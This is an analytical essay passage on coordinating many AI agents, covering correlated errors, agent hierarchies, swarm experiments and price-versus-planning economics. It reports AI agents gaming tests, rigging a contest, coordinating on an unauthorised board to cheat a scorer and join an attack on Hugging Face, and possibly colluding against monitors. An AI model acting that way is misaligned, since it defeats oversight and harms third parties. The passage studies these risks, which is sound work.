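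Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. One agent looked for a test that would appear neutral but was likely to favour its own language. The losers handed the program over to the winner, giving up what their users had asked for. That is probably a good result if all three agents work for one company, but if they work for three different people, two of those people didn't get what they asked for and may not have known there was a dispute.

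A single owner can prevent most such conflicts by checking that its instructions are compatible, although large organisations often fail to. With many owners, conflicting instructions are normal. If two instances of one model negotiate for a buyer and a seller, they are supposed to seek different prices, and a model that treated all its copies as one agent would act against the interests of at least one of its principals. Patel's argument therefore applies much better to a single company than to an open economy.

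It isn't clear why Mythos 5 did so much better. A LessWrong post about the experiments, also called *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, leaves open whether cooperation emerged by itself or Anthropic trained for it. If Anthropic did train for it, as OpenAI does and as Epoch AI forecast in 2025, that would support Patel's argument, because a developer that can train one cooperative model gets as many cooperative copies as it can run.

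### When agents need to differ

When Anthropic started 30 instances at the same time and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of changes to the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could choose any impressive project and talk to one another, but most chose one of the same two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

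Sameness helps when agents have to match, for example by all using the same date format, but hurts when they have to spread out. Suppose 30 agents each pick one of 30 equally urgent tasks without talking. If they pick at random, they cover about 19 tasks on average. If they all reason identically from the same information, they all pick the same one. Thinking about the others doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that expects the rest to take the first task will move to the second, and so will all its copies. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) describes earlier work on this problem, in which every agent forms the same prediction of what the others will do.

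In the simplest cases, clashes can easily be avoided by numbering the agents from 1 to 30 and having each take the task with its number. A planner or a shared list would also work. But somebody has to foresee that the agents will clash, and when they have many owners, nobody assigns the numbers. The same uniformity did more harm when Anthropic's agents competed for places in a job queue. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly outside the laboratory, where they have different histories and often run on different models, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

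### Errors that all the copies share

Copies also make the same mistakes, which makes them quite good at handling successive steps of a job but poor at checking one another's work. Suppose two agents are each wrong 20% of the time. If the job fails when either is wrong, it fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent and only 20% of the time when their errors always coincide. If the second agent checks the first one's work, so that the job fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with coinciding ones.

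Beaumaster and Schrater tested teams of three copies of the same model using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on each other's hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for hints. Each copy read a record of the first rounds and separately inferred which convention each player was using. A team failed if all three copies misjudged a player.

For players about whom there was some evidence, one copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The rate at which all three copies were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. With independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. One can express the loss as the number of independent observers that would fail equally rarely:

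effective observers = ln(probability that all are wrong) ÷ ln(probability that one is wrong)

Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are worth 1.64 independent observers by this measure, and three copies of Opus 5.5 are worth 1.11. Those two models come from different companies and differ in size, but successive versions of one model line show the same tendency. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the error rate of a single copy fell by about a third, while the rate of joint failure fell by less than a quarter. As models improve, they make fewer of the errors that vary between copies, so the errors that remain are mostly blind spots that every copy shares.

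At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was no more accurate on these players. Some shared error is unavoidable, because some cases are hard for everyone. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the pattern in people who labelled images, judged emotions or forecast events.

Larger numbers don't help either, at least in small models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on the answers to questions that test common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation ρ of about 0.7. For *N* forecasters, the effective number of independent ones is

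*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

which comes to about 1.4 for ten copies and can never exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4, for any number. Their measurements stayed close to that from 5 agents to 40. They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the answers people prefer. In a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Erdil and Besiroglu counted the shaping of preferences in planning's favour, but on this evidence some of the training that gives copies common aims may also give them common mistakes.

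Giving copies different roles has mixed results. In the betting experiment, it lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the errors of an "advocate" and a "domain expert" running on one model stayed strongly correlated on all six datasets (0.67 to 0.93). A "sceptic" was much more independent of the advocate on two of the datasets, but almost identical to it on another.

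Mixing models works somewhat better. In the Hanabi experiment, teams of different Claude models failed together less often than teams of Opus 5.5 copies, even though their members were individually less accurate. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models, compared with 0.68 between copies. But 0.40 is still far from zero, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them. A firm that mixes models to improve checking also gives up some of the sameness that Patel's firm depends on.

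Newer models have largely overcome failures in how agents behave. Mythos 5 usually gets the decisive fact shared and usually makes peace, and procedures can improve weaker models in some of the same ways. Errors that copies share have been much harder to fix, because even if an agent learns to ask what the others know, another copy has the same blind spot and gives the same wrong answer.

### Acting together against overseers

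The similarity that makes it hard for agents to divide up work could make it easier for them to act together against the people who oversee them. People who want to break a rule together have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust that nobody will back out. A copy can often predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself, without sending a message that a monitor could intercept. The 18 agents that chose the same branch name had in effect settled on a meeting place without communicating. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents kept matching one another's prices after they lost every direct channel.

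Similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Copies have an unusually good reason to cooperate, since each can expect the other to choose as it does. The agents could also communicate, but they all defected at the same time and lost most of what they could have earned.

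Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of a model could turn on their overseers without any plan or lasting common goal. If something in a situation leads one copy to misbehave, other copies that encounter it are likely to misbehave too. Agents inside an AI company often work on the same code and read the same documents, so one bad influence could reach many of them at once. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this risk. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents it watches might well react to the same influence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

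## Hierarchies and self-organised teams

Copies of one model still need a way to decide which of them does what. Their owner can put planners in charge of workers, or give the agents a goal and a place to exchange messages and let them organise themselves. AI companies have tried both, on jobs with ten to about 10,000 agents.

### How a hierarchy of agents works

Suppose a company wants its agents to write a database program. In a planner-and-worker hierarchy, the job goes through five steps:

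1. A planner splits the goal into parts, such as reading queries, storing records and recovering from a crash. If a part is still too big for one agent, another planner splits it again.
2. The planner delegates each part to a worker, with an instruction that covers whatever the worker needs to know about the other parts, such as the format in which records will arrive.
3. The workers carry out their parts and test them.
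4. An agent or a tool merges the parts into one program and sorts out any places where two workers have changed the same lines.
5. Other agents review the result and send faulty work back.

Problems with how a task was split often appear only when the parts are merged. If two workers each have to choose how to store dates, they may choose differently, and the mismatch will cause errors only when somebody combines their parts.

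A hierarchy also keeps each agent's context short, which is the advantage Epoch AI saw in teams generally. Lin suspects that short contexts matter more than working in parallel. A planner that never writes code has its context free for the plan, and workers can use their whole context for one narrow piece because they do no planning.

### The arithmetic of a billion workers

Suppose every manager directs ten agents. A billion workers then need 100 million managers, who need 10 million managers of their own, and so on up to a single agent at the top. For *W* workers and *b* reports per manager,

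levels of managers = log *W* ÷ log *b*

managers = (*W* − 1) ÷ (*b* − 1)

which comes to nine levels and about 111 million managers. Managers make up a tenth of all the agents. The share would be the same for a thousand workers, so the cost of the managers themselves is no obstacle to growth.

Distortion does get worse with size. An instruction from the top passes through nine handovers before it reaches a worker. If each handover preserves 98% of what the top agent meant, 0.98^9 or about 83% arrives. Reports on the way up go through nine more, so an agent at the top that gives an order and then reads how it went is relying on about 70%. Wider spans of control help:

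| Agents reporting to each manager | Levels of managers | Managers | Content that arrives at 98% per handover | Content that arrives at 90% per handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 111 million | 83% | 39% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 million | 90% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 million | 94% | 73% |

But a manager has to read what its subordinates write. A thousand reports of 1,000 tokens each would fill a million-token context in a single round. A manager with ten subordinates can easily read their reports, but a great deal gets left out as information passes up the hierarchy. If every agent's report is 1,000 tokens long, a billion workers write a trillion tokens in each round and the agent at the top reads 10,000.

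The 83% is probably too low for simple orders. An agent at the top can send the same document to all billion workers without anyone rewording it, so losses arise only where a manager has to turn a general aim into particular tasks. If a reviewer at each level restored nine-tenths of what the handover lost, 98% would survive all nine levels. However, a reviewer that is a copy of the manager would miss some of the same things.

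Disputes between branches are a bigger problem. Two workers picked at random from the billion have a 90% chance of belonging to different top-level branches, where the only manager they share is the one at the very top. If just one worker in a million had a dispute with a randomly chosen other worker each day, 900 disputes a day would reach that single agent. A hierarchy can therefore be very large only if most disputes are between workers close to each other in the hierarchy, or if workers can settle them without going up the chain. A planner that designs the whole job can try to arrange the work so that disputes stay local, but it can't do this for an economy in which any agent may deal with any other.

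### Cursor's database experiment

Earlier in 2026, Cursor had a swarm build a web browser, which worked as a demonstration but fell far short of finished software. The company then redesigned its system and, as Lin reports, compared the old and new designs on a job that had given the old one trouble. The job was to rewrite SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but not the original code, its tests or internet access. Both designs used the same models and had the same amount of time.

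Cursor graded the results on a test suite from the SQLite project, which contains millions of queries with known correct answers. It never told the agents that the suite existed, and staff checked the code for cheating afterwards. Cursor tried four combinations of models. In two of them, a single model (GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5) did both the planning and the work. In the other two, a stronger model (Opus 4.8 or Fable 5) did the planning and a cheap one, Composer 2.5, did the work.

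| Measure | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst single file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, Opus 4.8 as planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

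A merge conflict occurs when two agents have changed the same piece of code and the software can't combine their versions. Cursor gives the counts only for Grok 4.5. Staff paused its old run before the two-hour mark because it was going so badly, so these counts may show the gap between the old and new runs at its widest. The old run saved changes about 70 times as fast as the new one, 68,000 in all, but it was mostly redoing its own work and had slightly more than one conflict per change. At its pace, the new run would have saved roughly 2,000 changes in four hours, so it could have had as many as one conflict for every two changes. Much of the drop in conflicts therefore came from making far fewer changes.

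Every combination under the new design eventually passed the whole suite. The old design with Fable 5 as planner also passed, but it needed more than six times as much code. Anyone maintaining the program would notice that difference, which can't be seen from test scores alone.

Costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planning for Composer 2.5, to $10,565 for GPT-5.5 in both roles. Almost all of the difference came from the workers, which cost $411 in the cheaper run and $9,373 in the more expensive one, leaving about $930 and $1,190 for planning. Lin concludes that few moments in a large job need the strongest models, because a cheap model can follow a plan once a strong one has made it explicit. Cursor makes Composer 2.5, so it has an interest in that finding. The run with Fable 5 as planner also complicates the finding. Fable 5 used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost slightly less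 despite a higher price per token, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's, and the whole run cost substantially more.

### What Cursor changed

Some of the trouble arose when two planners, unaware of each other, designed the same feature in different ways. This is how the old Grok run ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Planners in the new system must make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and they must divide the work so that no two branches decide the same question.

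Other planners knew about each other and fought over the same files. They had different ideas about what the program should be, which no merging tool can fix. Agents now write their decisions into shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler (the program that turns code into something a machine can run) checks that reference. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references pass the resolution on to all the code that relied on those decisions.

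Workers also made conflicting changes. To resolve a conflict properly, a worker would have had to stop and take in the other agent's context, but in practice it overwrote the other change or abandoned its own. Cursor gave these conflicts to a neutral agent with no task of its own, which settles them for all the agents involved. A worker can also flag a file that has grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes to it while an outside agent breaks it up.

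One failure looked more like excessive politeness. The models had learned from working with people not to touch the core of a program, even when it needed to change. The new rules let an agent make a focused change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and adapts its own part.

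Errors pile up over a long run, so Cursor added several layers of review. Some reviewers read a worker's whole transcript, others see only its output or only the finished code, and some run on a different model. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers that miss different things catch much more together, as the experiments on shared errors would suggest. He suspects that review contributed a lot to the quality of the runs, though Cursor hasn't published a run without it.

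The last repair is a set of notes for later agents. The agents own a folder called the Field Guide, and its opening page goes into the context of every new agent. They decide what to put there, within a limit on the number of lines. Lin thinks surprises are the most useful entries, because a model's weights don't change during a run and the next agent would otherwise be surprised by the same thing. He compares the practice to how ants and termites coordinate by altering their surroundings, and calls the results promising but early.

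Only one of the repairs, the rule about who makes design decisions, concerns the chain of command. Most of the others are shared by the whole workforce, such as records, inspectors and a referee. They let agents settle clashes without sending them to the top, which a large hierarchy will need, judging by the arithmetic. AI agents also did the refereeing, so one company's software project already has a small version of AI-run governance.

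The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about hierarchies in general. Cursor ran it on its own product and chose a task on which the old version was known to do badly. Cursor changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which changes mattered. It compared two hierarchies but reported no test of a single agent doing the whole job, so one strong agent might have done as well.

The task was also unusually well suited to agents. It came with a complete written specification and a right answer to every query, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training. The design still didn't work with every model. Cursor had meant to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model went into runaway spirals, apparently because it took its instructions more literally. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead.

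### Teams without an assigned structure

Anthropic set a much less definite task, giving swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a store of code. Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams and work together. Others got a list of the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. In a third version, the prompt made one agent chief executive, with instructions for the rest to take assignments from it.

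The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and baffling interfaces. But naming a chief executive is a much weaker intervention than Cursor's. Cursor's planners never wrote code, and the software around them tracked decisions and resolved conflicts, whereas Anthropic's chief executive agent had a title and the forum. Because every version failed, the comparison is also weak evidence about which would be better at a job the agents could do.

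The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared program) that ended up in the final version. That share fell as swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, and fell steeply for the two oldest models. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were accepted. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

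Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured the share of code in each agent's files that other agents had written, and for the typical agent it was very low. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and had a high acceptance rate. Working in separate files is a sensible way to avoid conflicts and may be the best policy for many jobs, but someone still has to make the pieces of a game fit together.

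Anthropic got better results on a task in which the agents hardly had to depend on one another. It had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, again with a forum and identical instructions. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each was valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search assigned parts of the code independently.

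With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents had to stay within the core code, while the swarm could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core code. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. So the swarm's advantage came largely from its freedom to choose where to search. That advantage might also have depended on the forum, since copies of a model that choose alone tend to choose the same place.

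Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so the swarm missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Some of the swarm's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated search will eventually do better, but its figures don't yet show that.

### Mollick's change of mind

Ethan Mollick, the management teacher who writes One Useful Thing, used to believe that people would have to design agents' organisations. He now thinks the "bitter lesson" explains why he was wrong. This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power keep beating systems built on human expertise. People once wrote elaborate prompts to walk a model through each step of a task, but newer models plan the steps themselves. Mollick thinks models are starting to plan their own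 organisation in the same way.

His reasons are better than the analogy. He argues that much of management exists because organisations consist of people. Employees have their own goals, so firms need bonuses and supervision. They also know different things, and may forget to share what they know or prefer not to. Talking takes so long that adding staff to a late software project can make it later. AI agents don't seek promotions or hold meetings. He also points to how little structure OpenAI supplied for its Navier–Stokes run. When he asked OpenAI's Codex to brainstorm ideas for his newsletter, it started three agents by itself, and when he described three teams in a few sentences, it started 13.

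Parts of this are hard to reconcile with the experiments. Mollick writes that agents don't protect their turf, but Anthropic's agents did when their users had given them incompatible orders, until newer models learned to call a truce. Agents also failed to share decisive facts in most of the groups of four. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents, in effect doing the chief executive's job. The agents themselves organised the work within each group, where a great many messages had to reach the right readers. That is still impressive, because it is the part a human manager would have been least able to do.

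An informal test in the game Minecraft went less well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, researchers at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving settlement. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the survivors dropped most of their ambitious projects and turned to procedure. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat. The researchers said they had seen similar behaviour in coding agents.

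They also had teams of GPT and Claude agents fight each other in a strategy game. The GPT teams, which acted more like a hive, won six of seven games against Claude teams that had a single leader and voted on decisions. Because the teams ran on different models, the score doesn't show which way of organising works better. The settlement is only one run of one game, but it is evidence against the idea that agents are naturally free of bureaucracy.

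Mollick might answer that models will learn to do better, and OpenAI has been trying to teach them to. At its 2025 developer conference, the company presented multi-agent AI as a matter of strict architecture and formal hierarchy. Noam Brown had already said that the field was relying on strategies that involved too much hand-holding and wouldn't scale. According to Understanding AI, agents from OpenAI's multi-agent training now set up different structures for different tasks, which Brown called "a very difficult thing to train". These teams are self-organised only in that nobody assigns the roles for a particular task. OpenAI trained the agents to form teams, and they didn't always use that training in the way the company wanted.

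### The message board of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged at least 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they worked together. METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to examine the records.

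Because of a flaw in the test, many of the agents had a task that couldn't be done, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. About ten hours in, a newcomer began acting as coordinator. It reasoned that agents were duplicating too much work and that it should find ways to delegate instead of handling everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

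A group with no assigned structure developed a loose hierarchy. The coordinator sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% two days later, as other agents took the lead in the attack. One of them, which had just made an important breakthrough, began assigning agents to specialised "lanes". No leader could compel other agents to follow. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to join experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, and some agreed.

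Redwood Research describes how the agents also developed rules for using shared resources, with terms such as "hold", "veto" and "owner". In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and, when nobody vetoed, restored the file. The owner later thanked it for taking over. Another time, an agent proposed something with higher stakes and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, which was far too short for anyone to object. Other agents ignored holds or overwrote work that somebody had asked them to leave alone.

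Useful conventions were slow to catch on. An agent created the first personal mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Another agent invented the same thing about five hours later because the main board had become too crowded. The first clear case Redwood Research found of an agent copying the idea came about eight hours after that. Mailboxes later carried more than 19,000 messages. Digital signatures, which let readers check who wrote a message, appeared only on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents adopted them, but at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

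The agents on the board could change direction much faster than they could build institutions. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help the group. News of a promising result was enough to redirect them without orders from a commander.

METR couldn't determine how much of this coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It believes the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, because some experiments required one agent to sacrifice its own run to inform others. But the agents were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored the test, and they didn't find one in the days METR studied. METR's figures are also estimates, because it had to leave much of the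 reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

The agents also made a mistake about the scoring. They had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version made no such check, so the answers they worked out within hours would have been accepted. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get round the supposed check, and their message board, coordinators and system of vetoes let them pursue the mistake on a larger scale. A planner at the top might have made the same mistake, but it would have had only one assumption to check, and the people supervising it would have had only one agent to ask.

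### From one owner to several

Cursor's system handles hundreds of agents at a time, and 1,173 agents changed the same file during the old Grok run. The largest group with little assigned structure is OpenAI's 10,000. At ten reports per manager, 10,000 workers would need four levels of managers and a billion would need only nine. But Lin doesn't say how deep Cursor's hierarchies went, and OpenAI's mathematics run wasn't a hierarchy of that kind. Nobody has shown how much of an instruction is lost as it passes through even four levels of agents. The runs also lasted only a few hours to a few days, and Mollick says he doesn't know how self-organising agents would cope with the long, unglamorous work that takes up most of an organisation's time.

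Step three of the argument therefore remains open for a company that owns all of its agents. Companies can coordinate thousands of agents on one job, with planners or with little more than a message board, and both methods improved a lot within a year. So far, the limit seems to be the kind of job. Agents did well where they could check their progress or didn't depend on one another, and badly where the parts had to fit together and success was a matter of taste.

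Nearly every method in these experiments relies on the agents having the same principal, or at least the same purpose. Cursor's neutral agent can settle a conflict because both workers belong to Cursor and neither has anything to lose. If the workers belonged to competing companies, each company would want to know who had built the neutral agent. Shared notes would reveal business secrets, and a rival could plant false notes. A rival could also commit sabotage under a rule that lets any agent break the core of a program and leave a comment.

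The agents on the message board come closest to a counterexample, because each had its own task to pass. But they were all looking for the same trick, and one agent's discovery did not harm the others. They had little reason to lie to one another, yet they still needed signatures by the fifth day. Understanding AI raises the question of what will happen when models that have learned to cooperate meet strangers' agents on the open internet, since those agents might persuade the models to work against their own users.

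Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, illustrates the problem with a hundred fishing boats. A radio warning of whales sends 90 of them back to harbour, and the ten that ignore it come home with the catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time. Among people, fines and reputations make restraint worthwhile often enough, but agents with different owners don't yet have much of either. They conclude that making each agent behave well won't be enough if the well-behaved ones lose out to the rest. The story is an illustration and not a measurement, but it shows a problem that the single-company experiments leave out. An agent working for someone else has no reason to stand aside because a planner asks it to or a stranger posts a hold, though it might if it were paid.

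## What prices do, and whether an AI planner could replace them

Anthropic had a group of agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon flooded the system with background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

These agents competed even though they all worked for one company. Asking was free, and an agent that asked less often would have lost out to the others. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on better practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Charging for each place might work even if the agents don't cooperate.

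### Three agents and ten hours

Suppose a company has ten hours of computing time to give out today. Agent A is repairing a web shop, agent B is forecasting demand and agent C is making an advertisement. Each agent's first hour is worth the most and later hours are worth less:

- A: $50, $40, $30, $20, $10
- B: $36, $32, $28, $24, $16, $12, $8, $4
- C: $22, $18, $14, $9, $6, $3

If the hours are free, the agents want 19 of them. The company can raise the price until they want only ten.

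| Price per hour | Hours A wants | Hours B wants | Hours C wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| $5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| $11 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| $15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| $17 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

At $17, the ten hours go to the ten most valuable uses, worth $300 in total. If C had instead sent requests fastest and taken six hours, and B the other four, the total would have been $192 and the shop would still be broken.

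A planner could reach the same allocation by collecting all 19 values and picking the ten highest. With a price, nobody needs the whole list, because each agent compares the price with the value of its own uses and reports how many hours it wants.

The price works less well if one agent can influence it. Suppose A pretends to want only three hours. The price then stops at $15, and A pays $45 for work worth $120, a gain of $75 instead of the $72 it would have gained by being honest. The hour it gives up, which was worth $20 to A, goes to a use worth $16. Among thousands of agents, one agent's demand would hardly move the price.

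The outcome also depends on budgets. If A had only $20, it could buy just one hour at $17, however urgent the repair. Somebody at the company has to set the budgets, and that person needs some of the same knowledge about which jobs matter that a planner would need.

### The argument over socialist planning

Economists argued for decades about whether a planner could do this for a whole economy. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that it could not. A socialist state could let people trade consumer goods, so that a beer drinker could swap with a teetotaller. But the state would own all the factories, machines and materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

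Officials would still know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but they could not work out whether to get power from a river or a coal mine. Each project uses a different mix of labour, land and materials, and without prices officials would have no common unit for adding them up. Mises made exceptions for a household, where one person can see the whole process, and for state-run firms in a market economy, which can use market prices.

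The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s with a proposal that Jacek Kochanowicz summarises in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. Lange's Central Planning Board would set the prices of all inputs, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. Managers would keep their costs as low as possible and produce until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. This is the procedure in the table above, with the board as the seller. Lange thus kept prices in his planned economy, but he denied that they require private owners. Hayek objected that managers would have little reason to follow the rules honestly and that the board would need a great many inspectors.

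Lange later became more confident. In an essay published in 1967, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and claimed that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than half a second. The foreword to the 1990 edition recalls a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a complete and consistent plan for a single year. If calculating speed were the only obstacle, a machine a million times faster would finish in 11 days. The case against planning therefore has to rest on more than calculating speed.

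Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had already offered one. The planner's equations start from data about what people want and what resources exist, but no one person or office has those data. Experts can collect scientific knowledge in one place, but not what Hayek called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that the people who know the facts must make the decisions.

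Those people need to know very little about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users economise, though most of them never learn why it rose. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise as well. The adjustment spreads through the economy without anyone seeing the whole.

Later writers often add that much local knowledge is tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't put it into words. That idea owes more to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi than to Hayek's essay. An AI agent's owner can open any text the agent has read or written, and can copy its skills by copying its weights, without anyone having to explain them. Knowledge in a company's swarm can therefore be widely dispersed without being tacit, but there is too much of it for a planner to read in time, as with the 130 billion tokens of OpenAI's mathematics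 run.

Hayek also argued that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices. It would give each scarce resource a number showing its worth to the plan, and use those numbers to adjust to small changes without recalculating the whole plan. Economists call these numbers shadow prices. In the example, the shadow price of computing time is $16, because that is what an eleventh hour would add. On this view, an AI planner that abolished every market could still calculate with prices.

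### How few numbers a market needs

Hayek's claim about how little people need to know later became a mathematical result. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, and after him Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, asked how many numbers agents must exchange to confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. For *n* agents and *L* goods, counting money as one of the goods, a competitive market needs

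*n*(*L* − 1)

numbers. With three agents and two goods (money and computing hours) that makes three: the price and the hours that two of the agents take, since the third agent gets the rest. Ten thousand agents and 30 goods would need 290,000. Under the theorem's conditions, no other method that always gives an efficient result, and in which each agent responds only from what it knows itself, can manage with fewer.

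The conditions are demanding. Each agent's benefit must depend only on what it receives itself, so the result doesn't cover agents that interfere with one another. Each extra unit must be worth less than the last, as in the example, and goods must be finely divisible. Agents must also respond honestly. The formula gives only how many numbers are needed to confirm a good allocation once someone has proposed it, and finding one can take many more.

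Strong economies of scale break the second condition. Suppose two hours are available. Agent D needs both hours to train a small model worth $30, and one hour alone is useless to it. Agent E would pay up to $20 for one hour and has no use for a second. D should get both hours. But at $15 an hour or less, the two agents together want three hours. Between $15 and $20, only E buys, and one hour goes unused. Above $20, nobody buys. No single hourly price gives both hours to D, but the company could do so by charging $21 for one hour and $25 for the pair.

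Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal showed in a 2006 paper that any procedure that is sure to find an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, so a planner can't avoid discovering prices. But the planner may need a separate price for every combination of items, and different prices for different agents. Thirty items can form more than a billion combinations. In the worst case, the communication required grows exponentially with the number of items.

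These limits apply to planners as well as markets, but they concern the worst case. A planner that designed the work may already know that D needs both hours. It can then compare whole plans instead of waiting for a price to settle.

AI development involves many decisions like this. Erdil pointed out in his interview with Patel that a company with twice as many chips can train a better model as well as run twice as many copies, so its output more than doubles. An hourly price is a poor guide to how large the next training run should be.

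### Firms as a substitute for prices

Coase argued that companies exist, even if prices coordinate well, because making deals in a market has transaction costs. A firm avoids many of these costs by replacing separate deals with a general agreement that employees will do what managers tell them, within limits.

A simple model shows what happens when AI makes both methods cheaper. Suppose it costs *t* to arrange any activity through the market, while the *n*th activity inside a firm costs *c* × *n*, because larger firms are harder to run. The firm takes on activities until the two costs are equal, so its size is

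*n* = *t* ÷ *c*

With *t* at $100 and *c* at $1, the firm has 100 activities. If AI halves both, it still has 100. If AI makes internal coordination ten times cheaper and market deals only twice as cheap, the firm grows to 500. If those savings are reversed, it shrinks to 20. Falling costs alone don't favour either method. Patel expects automated firms to grow because he thinks internal costs will fall further, but agents that can search and bargain for almost nothing would tend to make firms smaller.

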